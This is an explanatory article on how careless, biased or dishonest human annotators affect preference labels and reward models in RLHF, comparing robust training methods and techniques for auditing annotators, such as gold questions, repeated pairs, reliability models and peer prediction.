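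This is roughly what the formula predicts, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and the gap between the scores shrinks long before their order changes. A developer who monitored accuracy alone could miss the damage. The swaps also added to any errors already in the dataset, so the true error rates were higher.

The scores were also a misleading measure of progress. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to choose the best, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were wrong, choosing the top-scoring answer was no better than choosing at random. The top score still rose as the number of candidates grew, because the maximum of a larger set of numbers tends to be higher.

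Randomly swapping labels made the reward model depend more on answer length, even though the swaps didn't favour longer answers. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent of them swapped. With half the labels swapped, longer answers still tended to rank higher. The coin-toss formula leaves out this effect, so it understates the harm from carelessness.

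Swapping the labels on the closest 30 per cent of pairs nearly destroyed the gap between winners and losers, while swapping them on the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact. Wu's explanation is that the reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. This test is harsher than ordinary carelessness, though, because every swapped label is wrong, whereas a person who can't tell two answers apart will be right about half the time.

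Random labels reduce a reward model's accuracy more on some subjects than on others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced between a quarter and all of a reward model's training labels with random ones. Accuracy on safety questions stayed above 74 per cent until every label was random. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions, for which developers are more likely to need specialists.

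*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels using the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6 per cent of them differed from the labels that the same scores would have given without noise. These differences arose because the formula randomly favours the lower-scoring answer some of the time, not because any annotator was careless or dishonest. Results followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The theory predicts that trend only when there are more comparisons, which fits the idea that extra labels can compensate for random errors.

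### How much can robust training restore?

Robust training methods try to learn from data with wrong labels without first identifying which labels are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an older correction for use with DPO. The correction subtracts the expected contribution of reversed labels and divides the result by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels that are reversed. Reversed labels shrink the majority's margin by this factor, so the division restores it. The division also magnifies chance variation in the data, and the method fails when ε is one half because the divisor is zero.

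Wang and colleagues change the training penalty. In ordinary training, a label affects the reward model's scores most when it strongly contradicts them. With the new penalty, such a label has less effect the more it contradicts the scores, so an isolated mistake does less harm.

They reversed 0, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels in two datasets and trained reward models on each version. Each reward model then picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 judged whether that answer beat the language model's default one. The table shows the percentage of wins.

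| Reward model and task | Ordinary training, no added errors | Ordinary, 20% reversed | Ordinary, 40% reversed | Robust, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 71.6 |

At a 40 per cent error rate, robust training recovered between 28 and 82 per cent of the loss. It also did slightly better than ordinary training when Wang and colleagues added no errors, perhaps because the original datasets already contain errors. The Qwen dialogue result of 43.9 per cent means that picking answers with that reward model was worse than taking the default answer.

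Developers rarely know the true error rate, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to adjust. They prove that setting it too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that everyone would agree on the better answer if no labels were wrong. Suppose that all the labels are honest, 80 per cent of people prefer answer A, and the developer sets the error rate at 20 per cent. The method will treat the minority's labels as mistakes and estimate that everyone prefers A.

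Gao and colleagues found that filtering out doubtful pairs helped when errors clustered on close pairs, even though the best filters discarded more than half the data. Filtering did not help against random flips, which are equally common among clear and close pairs. The filter also relied on the reward model that supplied the correct labels, and a developer would not have that model.

### When the wrong labels share a direction

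*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of random and biased errors. The researchers reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's dataset, either at random or so that shorter answers seemed better, and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on the result. They tested ordinary DPO, Dr. DPO, which other researchers designed for noisy labels, and their own method, GAPO. GAPO nudges the model towards weaker preferences and gives less weight to the pairs whose gap shrinks the most. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which each model favoured the correct answer.

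| Labels reversed | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

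With 10 per cent of labels reversed, ordinary DPO lost 1 point when the errors were random and 11.6 points when they depended on length. DPO did better with 20 per cent reversed than with 10 in both conditions, so small differences deserve little weight, but the gap between the two kinds of error is far larger.

Both robust methods performed fairly well with 10 per cent biased errors. At 20 per cent, Dr. DPO fell below the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve, and at 40 per cent it was well below ordinary DPO. A likely reason is that the biased labels agree with one another, so once a model has learned their pattern, the honest labels look like mistakes. GAPO declined more gradually but was no better than ordinary DPO at 40 per cent.

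Reversing 10 per cent of the labels takes more than 10 per cent of the annotators, because annotators who always choose the shorter answer, for example, will often agree with careful ones by accident. If careful annotators choose the shorter answer half the time, 20 per cent of the labels must come from annotators who always choose it to make 10 per cent of all labels wrong.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) also found that systematic bias did more harm than random noise, in a model that combines the scores of several AI judges. Its simulated annotators rated individual answers, and the biased ones scored them up to two points too high or too low. That bias would cancel out if an annotator compared two answers, because both would gain or lose the same number of points, but a preference for longer answers would remain.

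Training methods that use only the pooled labels can't distinguish a shared habit from a shared preference. If 50.5 per cent of labels favour the longer answer, the annotators may be honest and almost evenly divided, or 10 per cent of the labels may come from people who choose the longer one without reading either. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know who supplied each label or find other evidence of what careful people would choose.

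## How can annotators be checked when there is no right answer?

An annotator who chooses answer B may have read both answers and preferred B, or may have tossed a coin, and the label is the same either way. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of careful people prefer A, and annotators judge 70 per cent of items carefully and toss a coin for the rest. Of every 100 labels, 29 go to B, 14 from careful judgments and 15 from coin tosses. A developer who threw out every label for B would discard almost as many careful labels as careless ones, and would keep the 15 careless labels that landed on A.

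Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses to the prompt "What is the history of the bed?", from the public dataset Helpsteer. They could not tell which response was better, so they could not call a preference for either one a mistake. A developer also cannot judge one annotator by how well the finished model performs, because training mixes that person's labels with everyone else's and often with labels from AI systems. The remaining option is to look for patterns across many labels from the same person.

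### Agreement with an expert

A developer can ask a trusted expert to label some of the same pairs and count how often the annotator agrees. For one pair, let p be the probability that a careful annotator chooses answer A, and p_e the probability that the expert does. Define

c = 4(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2)

A careful annotator then matches the expert with probability (1 + c)/2, and someone who tosses a coin matches half the time. For an annotator with careful share η, the match rate over many pairs is

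(1 + c̄η)/2

where c̄ is the average of c. It is 1 if the expert and all careful annotators always make the same choice, and 0 if they have no preference between the answers. If the expert and the careful annotators would each pick the more popular answer 77 per cent of the time, c̄ is about 0.3.

The match rate depends only on the product of c̄ and η, so a developer can't work out η from it without knowing c̄. For instance, Anthropic's agreement rate of 63 per cent fits both an η of 1 with a c̄ of 0.26 and an η of 0.65 with a c̄ of 0.4.

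Even when c̄ is known, the check needs a lot of labels. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish an η of 0.8 from an η of 1, with a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction. If c̄ is 0.3, the two match rates are m₀ = 62 per cent and m₁ = 65 per cent. The usual approximation for the number of items is

n = [1.645 × (√(m₀(1 − m₀)) + √(m₁(1 − m₁))) / (m₁ − m₀)]²

which comes to about 2,800. At 1,000 labels a week, the rate that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration, the expert would have to relabel nearly three weeks of the annotator's work. They point out that a company with the budget for this could have the expert do the labelling, and would then need a way to check the expert.

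Extreme cases are much easier to detect. At the same c̄, an annotator who flips a coin matches the expert 50 per cent of the time, and about 115 items are enough to tell them from a careful annotator. A saboteur who reverses every choice matches 35 per cent of the time, and about 27 items are enough.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a limit on how well any test can perform, even one that uses the true value of p for each pair. If 60 per cent of careful people prefer A on every pair, an annotator with an η of 0.8 chooses A 58 per cent of the time. Their formula implies that any test would need at least about 1,900 labels to tell this annotator from a careful one with a combined error rate of 10 per cent. If 90 per cent prefer A, the minimum drops to about 55, so close pairs are of little use for checking annotators.

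They applied this limit to four public datasets. In three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, Helpsteer and UltraFeedback), reducing the errors to a reasonable level took roughly 100 to 500 audited items per annotator, even in this best case. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. The values of p came from reward models or ratings (GPT-4's ratings, for UltraFeedback), so the range is a rough guide to how hard such pairs are for people.

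Whether this check catches a careful impostor depends on what the expert knows. A real nurse would often disagree about drug doses with someone posing as a nurse, but an expert without medical training might prefer the same polished answer as the impostor and find nothing wrong.

### Labelling the same pair twice

A self-consistency check replaces the expert with the annotator's own earlier label. The developer slips some pairs into the queue a second time and counts how often the two labels match. Careful people sometimes change their minds, so Liu and colleagues assume that a careful annotator repeats their choice with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest wavering. A coin-flipper repeats theirs half the time. The match rate is therefore

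1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, an annotator with an η of 0.8 matches their own earlier labels 86 per cent of the time, while a fully careful annotator does so 95 per cent of the time. Telling the two apart with a 5 per cent error rate in each direction takes about 110 repeated pairs, compared with 2,800 for the expert check.

That comparison depends heavily on δ. Liu and colleagues did not measure it. They used 0.02 in their main calculations about pay, which means that careful people repeat their choices 99 per cent of the time, and tried values up to 0.2. Wu's participants objected to only 9 per cent of the choices that had been secretly swapped, which gives some reason to expect more wavering on close pairs. If careful people repeated their choices only 80 per cent of the time, δ would be 0.4 and the check would need about 530 repeated pairs. The developer also has to know δ to interpret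 the result, because an honest annotator with a δ of 0.28 has the same 86 per cent match rate as the careless one in the example.

The formula also assumes that an annotator who is careless about a pair the first time is careless about it the second time. If attention varies independently between the two occasions, a reliable match requires care both times, so η² replaces η. The careless annotator's match rate then falls to about 79 per cent, and roughly 40 repeated pairs are enough.

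If annotators label 11 pairs twice and must match their first label on at least nine, about 3 per cent of coin-flippers would pass and fewer than 2 per cent of careful annotators would fail. If the contractor who confessed to Cox picked the better answer a quarter of the time, as in the earlier example, they would match their own labels only 62.5 per cent of the time and would probably fail a longer check too.

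Repeating a comparison to check an annotator's consistency won't expose a saboteur who always picks the worse answer, because they are as consistent as an honest annotator. So is a careful impostor, since someone who prefers the more polished answer once will probably prefer it again. Someone who always chooses the longer answer without reading either will make the same choice every time and score better than a careful person. Copying a language model's choices could have much the same effect.

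### Gold questions

Most pairs have no answer that nearly everyone would accept, but some do, and a developer can mix these in with the ordinary pairs as gold questions. They have a c close to 1 in the expert check, so each one gives far more information than an ordinary pair. If careful people never get them wrong, an annotator with an η of 0.8 gets 90 per cent right and has less than a 5 per cent chance of answering 29 in a row correctly. If careful people get 2 per cent of gold questions wrong, the developer needs about 65 of them and has to allow a few mistakes.

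Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose two requirements for the questions used to test annotators. The answer must be certain, and the question must look like the rest of the work, because otherwise annotators can be careful only on the test questions. To find suitable pairs, they run a reward model over the unlabelled data and pick those where its predicted probability is furthest from 50 per cent. Human experts can then remove any that are still debatable. For the most certain tenth of pairs, the reward model's choice matched the existing label more than 90 per cent of the time on most of the six datasets they tried. Two other reward models gave similar results.

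They then recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two responses. Each person labelled nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. Half the participants saw the gold questions unaltered, and the other half saw them with an added line telling them which response to select, as in a conventional attention check. Everyone knew that there was a check and that passing it earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The table shows how accurately people answered the other seven questions.

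| Type of check | Passed the check | Failed the check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated the groups better, as Liu, Cai and colleagues expected. But with only seven scored answers per person, chance could easily make one gap four points larger than the other. The people who failed also did much better than they would have by guessing at random. The researchers needed to score the other seven questions, so they chose pairs with fairly clear answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who pass gold questions also take care over close pairs.

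Two gold questions are far too few to judge an individual, because an annotator who answers by coin flip gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

A reward model is also a questionable source of correct answers for checking annotators. If it has learned to favour long responses, some of the pairs it is surest about may be those where one response is much longer, and an annotator who always picks the longer one would pass. A saboteur who reverses every choice fails at once, but one who spots the easy pairs can answer those honestly and mislabel the others. Questions that almost anyone can answer also won't expose someone posing as a nurse. A real nurse would have to write pairs where the more polished response contains a dangerous dose.

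### Estimating reliability from everyone's labels

A developer can use a statistical model to estimate annotators' reliability from the labels it already has. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene described the basic method for several observers classifying the same cases. The method guesses the true classes, uses those guesses to estimate each observer's error rates, and then revises the guesses by giving more weight to the reliable observers. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

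Versions for preference data put Bradley–Terry scores in place of the true classes. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker a reliability β and assume that the worker prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

A β of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 0 describes a coin-flipper, and −1 describes a saboteur. To update β, the method adds up the score gaps d between the answer the worker chose and the one they rejected, counting a gap as negative if they chose the lower-scoring answer. The new value is

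β = Σd / (2 Σκd²)

where κ is a weight calculated from the previous estimates.

Suppose three annotators each label ten pairs, the current scores in each pair differ by 1, and β starts at 1 for every annotator, which means all their labels are initially trusted. Then κ is 0.231 for every label and the denominator is 4.62.

| Annotator | Chose the higher-scoring answer | Σd | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
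| Ana | 7 times out of 10 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Ben | 5 times out of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | 3 times out of 10 | −4 | −0.87 |

With equal weights, the 30 labels would split 15 to 15 between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring answers. With the new values, the method ignores Ben's labels and counts Carl's in reverse, so the labels support the current scores again. This reversal makes a saboteur who is consistent enough as useful as an honest annotator. The method then recalculates the scores and repeats the process.

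If the starting scores had been reversed, the model would have fitted the labels equally well, but Carl would have come out at 0.87 and Ana at −0.87. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) shows that in any such model, reversing every score and every annotator's reliability leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper's own method starts with all scores at zero and equal trust in every annotator, so the larger group determines the direction of the scores. It found the right direction in about 99 per cent of simulated cases in which reliable annotators were the majority.

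These models therefore fail when a majority of annotators share a habit, whether or not they planned it. Suppose three of five annotators always choose the longer answer without reading either one, while the other two read carefully and choose the longer answer on 9 pairs out of 20. The scores will reflect length. If the gaps are again 1, each careful annotator gets a β of about −0.22 in the first update, so the method gives their labels little weight and counts them in reverse. It gives the other three annotators the highest possible reliability.

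This matters most for specialist work. In the earlier example of a vendor who did not check whether its recruits were really cardiologists, 75 per cent were impostors. If the impostors all preferred the more fluent answer, a reliability model would rate the real cardiologists as unreliable. The same model could expose the impostors if real cardiologists were the majority.

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 comparisons in which workers judged which of two faces was older. It ordered 79.21 per cent of pairs correctly, against 79.01 per cent for a plain Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller set about the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.59 and 68.04 per cent, and an older reliability model called Crowd-BT did slightly better than both. The gain on faces may be small because the dataset's collectors had already used gold questions to remove bad workers. When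 Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, the reliability models held up much better than the plain one. However, the spammers never exceeded 44.4 per cent of workers, so these tests give little evidence about how the models would handle a dishonest majority.

Faces also have a known age, and each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, while an answer from a language model may appear in only one. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this problem by training a neural network to score items it hasn't seen before, so annotators don't need to label the same pairs. They tested the method on control tasks, such as robot movements, instead of text. They also describe methods for language models, including RE-PO, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct, and gives doubtful labels less weight.

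Under the β model, someone who skims may pass every gold question and still add little on close pairs. An annotator with a β of 0.5 would choose the better answer 60 per cent of the time on a pair where an ideal annotator would do so 70 per cent of the time. On pairs as clear as the gold questions in the Prolific experiment, which a reward model rated above 99.99 per cent certain, the same annotator would be right about 99 per cent of the time. The model with a careful share η does not allow for such an annotator, because in that model carelessness is equally likely on easy and hard pairs.

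### Paying people to agree with their peers

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) combines a reward for agreeing with one peer and a penalty for agreeing with another. The penalty is needed because, if every match earned a bonus, annotators could collect it by all choosing the answer on the left.

Suppose Ana compares answers A and B and chooses A. The rule adds a third answer, C. One peer compares C with B, and another compares C with A. Ana's choice suggests that B is weak and A is strong, so she should expect the first peer to prefer C and the second to prefer A. If both do, she earns 2 units. If both do the opposite, she loses 2, and otherwise she gets nothing. Had she chosen B, the gains and losses would be reversed.

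If all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely, and everyone independently reports each pair in its true order 80 per cent of the time, Ana earns an average of 0.24 units by reporting what she thinks. On average, she earns nothing by tossing a coin and loses 0.24 units by reversing her choices. If she is careful on only a share η of pairs, she earns an average of 0.24η. The rule can therefore reward care without anyone knowing the right answers.

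Chen and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, honest reporting is each annotator's best choice if everyone else is honest. If people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C more strongly than they prefer A to B or B to C. Annotators must be similar enough that it doesn't matter who gets which pair. They must also care only about money, which rules out a saboteur with a grudge, and the proof doesn't account for the effort of reading. When everyone uses the same strategy, honesty pays more than any alternative except reversing every choice, which pays exactly the same.

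The researchers tested the rule on the sushi preferences of 249 women of similar age and regional background, chosen to fit its assumptions better, and averaged 100 payments for each woman. More than 75 per cent would have earned a positive amount with their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. So up to a quarter would have earned nothing or lost money even with their real preferences. The researchers report that the rule still worked reasonably well with more varied groups, but they expect it to have trouble with political opinions and other subjects that sharply divide people.

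Paying annotators for their effort makes the rule expensive. If careful reading takes a minute longer than tossing a coin, and the developer wants to pay $15 an hour for that minute, honest annotators must earn an extra 25 cents per comparison. Since their average gain is 0.24 units, each unit must be worth about $1.04, and the payment for a single comparison could vary by $2 in either direction.

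A shared habit is a more serious problem. If all annotators choose the longer answer, their choices are perfectly consistent with one another, and the average payment in the example rises from 0.24 to 0.67 units. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that annotators base their reports only on their own preferences and chance. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) studies a related rule, which pays people for ranking several items in a similar order to their peers. The paper explicitly limits its guarantee that honesty pays best to cases where people can't coordinate on some outside ordering of the items. Annotators could coordinate on answer length, since they can all see it.

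The rule for comparisons also needs at least three answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine, which would have been enough. Anthropic's workers saw two at each turn, so the company would have had to generate more answers and collect more labels to use the rule.

### How different annotators would score

The table collects the illustrative numbers. They are calculated with c̄ = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, assuming that careful people get 98 per cent of gold questions right, the expert and the peers are honest and qualified, length is unrelated to quality, and the impostor's choices on specialist questions are unrelated to the right answer.

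| Annotator | Matches the expert | Matches own earlier label | Gold questions right | Average peer payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and qualified | 65% | 95% | 98% | 0.24 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Saboteur who reverses every choice | 35% | 95% | 2% | −0.24 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Careful impostor, general questions | 65% | 95% | 98% | 0.24 |
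| Careful impostor, specialist questions | 50% | 95% | 50% | 0 |

A reliability model would produce much the same pattern as the expert column, with the other annotators taking the expert's place.

The columns for agreement with the expert and self-consistency identify these people better together than any single column does. Someone who matches neither the expert nor their own earlier choices is probably guessing. Someone who disagrees with the expert but repeats their own choices has a stable way of deciding, which the developer needs to identify. It could reflect a habit, a lack of expertise or an honest difference of opinion. High self-consistency with an expert match rate well below 50 per cent suggests sabotage or a worker who has misread the instructions.

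A careful impostor cannot be told apart from an honest annotator on general questions, so a developer who promised a client the opinions of nurses needs evidence that the annotators are nurses, as well as evidence about their labels.

### Should pay depend on the score?

Once a developer has a score for each annotator, it can pay annotators for good scores. Liu and colleagues compare two simple schemes. A threshold bonus pays a fixed extra amount to anyone who passes, say, 90 of 100 checks. Linear pay rises with every check passed. The researchers measure how much worse off the developer is under each scheme than if it could observe η directly and pay for it.

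They prove that with n checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best threshold bonus and 1/n under linear pay. No scheme can shrink it faster than 1/n, although another scheme might have a smaller loss at the same rate. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 divides the loss by ten under linear pay, but by slightly less than four under the best threshold bonus.

The reason is that, under a threshold, extra care improves the chance of a bonus mainly for annotators close to the pass mark. Those well above it can relax a little and lose almost nothing, so annotators settle just above the mark, where some still miss the bonus through bad luck. Annotators who dislike risk want compensation for that, and the developer has to pay it. Under linear pay, one unlucky check lowers pay only slightly. If annotators didn't mind risk, a suitable linear scheme would reach the ideal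 result with any number of checks.

An earlier result by other economists favoured threshold bonuses, for which the loss can shrink exponentially. It applies when people choose between a few fixed levels of effort, such as working and not working. Liu and colleagues reasonably object that annotators can be careful on any share of the items. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the threshold result to a broader class of tests in their paper on golden questions. They also favour bonuses because a pass mark gives the developer clearer control over how careful annotators choose to be.

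The practical difference between the schemes may be small. In one numerical example from Liu and colleagues, the loss under linear pay was about 0.0123/n, where n is the number of checks, compared with an ideal payoff of about 0.30. With 100 checks, the loss is less than a tenth of a per cent of the ideal payoff. However, the researchers made up the functions for effort and the value of good labels, so a real company's losses could be much larger.

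The choice of check probably matters more. At an η of 0.9, a repeated pair with a δ of 0.1 carries about 24 times as much information as an expert's label with a c̄ of 0.3, so a developer using the expert would need about 24 times as many checked items to get the same result from linear pay.

These proofs assume that a careless annotator chooses between answers at random. Paying for self-consistency gives that annotator a reason to always choose the longer answer instead, which takes no more effort and earns the maximum. The developer would then be paying people to replace random errors with biased ones, which do more harm to the reward model.

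Some habits are easy to detect. If careful annotators choose the longer answer about half the time, someone who chooses it 12 times in a row stands out. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier model, FactorBT, that estimates how strongly each worker responds to irrelevant features such as an answer's position on the screen. But the developer has to list the features in advance, and length is sometimes a good reason to prefer an answer. Gold questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better would remove the incentive to always choose the longer one, as long as annotators couldn't recognize them.

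## When does screening remove honest people?

Suppose 50 of a vendor's 1,000 annotators are dishonest, and a check flags 90 per cent of the dishonest annotators and 10 per cent of the honest ones. The check classifies 90 per cent of all annotators correctly, but it flags 45 dishonest people and 95 honest ones, so about 68 per cent of the people it flags are honest.

In general, if a share π of annotators are dishonest, and the check flags a share h of the dishonest and f of the honest, the honest share of the people it flags is

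(1 − π)f / ((1 − π)f + πh)

If 5 per cent of people are dishonest (π) and screening catches 90 per cent of them (h), most accusations are correct only if screening flags fewer than 4.7 per cent of honest people (f). The same arithmetic explains why impostors filled studies of rare groups. In screening, the dishonest are the rare group, so even a low rate of false accusations can fill the list of suspects with honest people.

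Excluding all 140 flagged annotators would cut the dishonest share from 5 to 0.6 per cent. If the 95 honest people among them were a random sample, the vendor would only have to pay to replace them. But a check that looks for disagreement tends to flag honest people whose preferences differ from the majority's. Suppose 190 of the 950 honest annotators (20 per cent) prefer short answers, the rest prefer long ones, and all 95 wrongly flagged people are in the short-answer group. That group would then make up only 11 per cent of the remaining honest annotators, and the reward model would underestimate how many people prefer short answers.

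### Preferences formed on the spot

A Mechanical Turk worker either owns a kayak or doesn't, so a worker whose answer changed when it determined eligibility for a paid study was probably lying. But an annotator may not have a preference between two chatbot answers until someone asks for one, so an annotator whose answer changes may still be honest.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply sixty years of behavioural science on this point to RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic later described how people construct preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The wording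 of the question can affect those preferences, whereas rewording a question about kayaks might confuse people but would not change who owns one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment that changes only the question in order to steer the preferences people express.

Inconsistent answers can still carry information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. This person would give the same label twice only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), the same rate as the contractor who confessed to Cox. An honest annotator whose preferences were all this weak would fail the earlier test with 11 repeated pairs about 84 per cent of the time.

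### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for conflicts, which they defined as one person giving two very similar items scores at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found conflicts in 136 of 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and in 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

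Both figures probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, the prompts matched in 135 of the 136 conflicts, but the responses matched in only 65, and different responses can deserve different scores. A much larger pool of PRISM pairs gave a rate of about 55 per cent, but the researchers matched that pool by prompt, so it probably contains many different answers to the same question.

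The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 70.8 per cent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

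In 44 of the PRISM conflicts, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 (57%) | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge | 14 (32%) | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
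| Measurement artefact: the person misread or misunderstood | 4 (9%) | 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the question |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

The researchers classified only the repeats that conflicted, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are. They also relied on their own judgment, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. This largely explains why they classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 another may have thought it was fine both times and used the scale differently. Preference labels avoid this problem because annotators choose an answer instead of a number, so the rates may not apply to those labels.

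Inattention is a simpler explanation for these conflicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Still, a single label can't distinguish inattention from a lack of preference, because a careful person with no preference between two greetings may choose at random. If a developer repeats pairs like that to test self-consistency, the result will depend on the pairs as well as on the annotator.

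### Are steadier annotators better?

Ghafouri and colleagues also gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency ratio. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in their ratings of random sets of prompts. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the average rating by about 6.6 points, half the gap. However, the paper's abstract gives the whole gap as the effect of filtering.

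To see whether filtering changed verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering flipped the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. According to their appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts flipped when only the steadier half voted, and 11 when only the less steady half did. These add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the reported figure seems to combine the flips from two opposite filters. A developer who kept only the steadier half would flip 17 verdicts, or 11.3 per cent. Ordinary data might show fewer flips, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts.

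The new verdicts may not be better, because the ratio measures variation between different prompts, not whether people repeat a judgment. Suppose Dora gives 80 to every prompt about child harm and 20 to every prompt about privacy, however mild or serious. Her ratings don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is zero. Emil gives 20 to the mild prompts and 80 to the serious ones in both themes, so his ratio is about 1, the same as for random groups of prompts. The filter would keep Dora and remove Emil, even though he paid more attention to what the prompts asked for. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call any benefit an open question.

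Age, gender, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the differences in the ratio, so a vendor couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent people in advance. They do predict opinions, but weakly. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. Traits explained about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 7 per cent when their interactions were included. Filtering on the ratio could therefore remove the more lenient opinions without changing the demographic mix much.

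### Who do agreement filters remove?

Honest annotators often disagree about which answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged every pair. Annotators diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. In a hand-coded sample, the most common cause was how long or detailed the answers were, which contributed to 38 and 44 per cent of cases respectively. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14 and 24 per cent. An honest annotator who likes detail can therefore look much like a low-effort annotator who always picks the longer answer.

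The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly. Outsiders usually can't tell which annotators such decisions affect. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. The paper calls for these developers to release each annotator's labels.

The most direct evidence on who gets removed comes from *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers found only two suitable datasets that still contained known spammers. One had safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other had survey responses from 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers ranked everyone with three common methods. Two are based on agreement, and the third, MACE, estimates how often each annotator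 gives the true answer.

On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method at any cut-off classified people more accurately than removing nobody, so at least half of the people each method flagged were not spammers, much as in the example with 1,000 annotators. On the safety ratings, two methods helped slightly if they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent of annotators. Removing more people moved the average ratings away from those of the honest annotators.

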